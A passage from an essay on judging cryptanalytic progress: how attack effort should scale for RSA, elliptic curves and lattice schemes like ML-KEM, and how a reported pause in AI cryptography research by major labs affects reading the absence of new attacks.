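For RSA, how the work grows with key size matters more than the next record. By the sieve formula, a 1,024-bit number should take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years at the efficiency of September's run. If someone factored one in 90 GPU-years, better software or newer hardware might explain it. But if the same program on the same machines needed only three times as much work as for RSA-896, it would almost certainly be using a better algorithm. The same check works for elliptic curves, where ten extra bits of key should make the general attack 32 times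 slower.

For lattices, the estimate to follow is how many quantum operations the attack needs at n = 256, the size that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. A drop from more than 2^1,000 to 2^300 would show that the attack can improve quickly at that size, though it would not threaten anyone directly. An attack that ran on ordinary computers and used the lattice's structure to beat generic methods, even in small dimensions, would be more urgent because attackers would not have to wait for a quantum computer.

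Defenders' deadlines are worth watching too, especially if Britain's NCSC, which has so far kept to its existing timetable, brings its own forward.

A lack of new attacks will be harder to interpret than it was this summer. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all paused this research after a request from the US government. While the pause lasts, new public attacks are more likely to come from universities, smaller companies and developers outside the US. A few months without one would be weak evidence that the ciphers are safe, because the companies with the strongest models wouldn't be looking.
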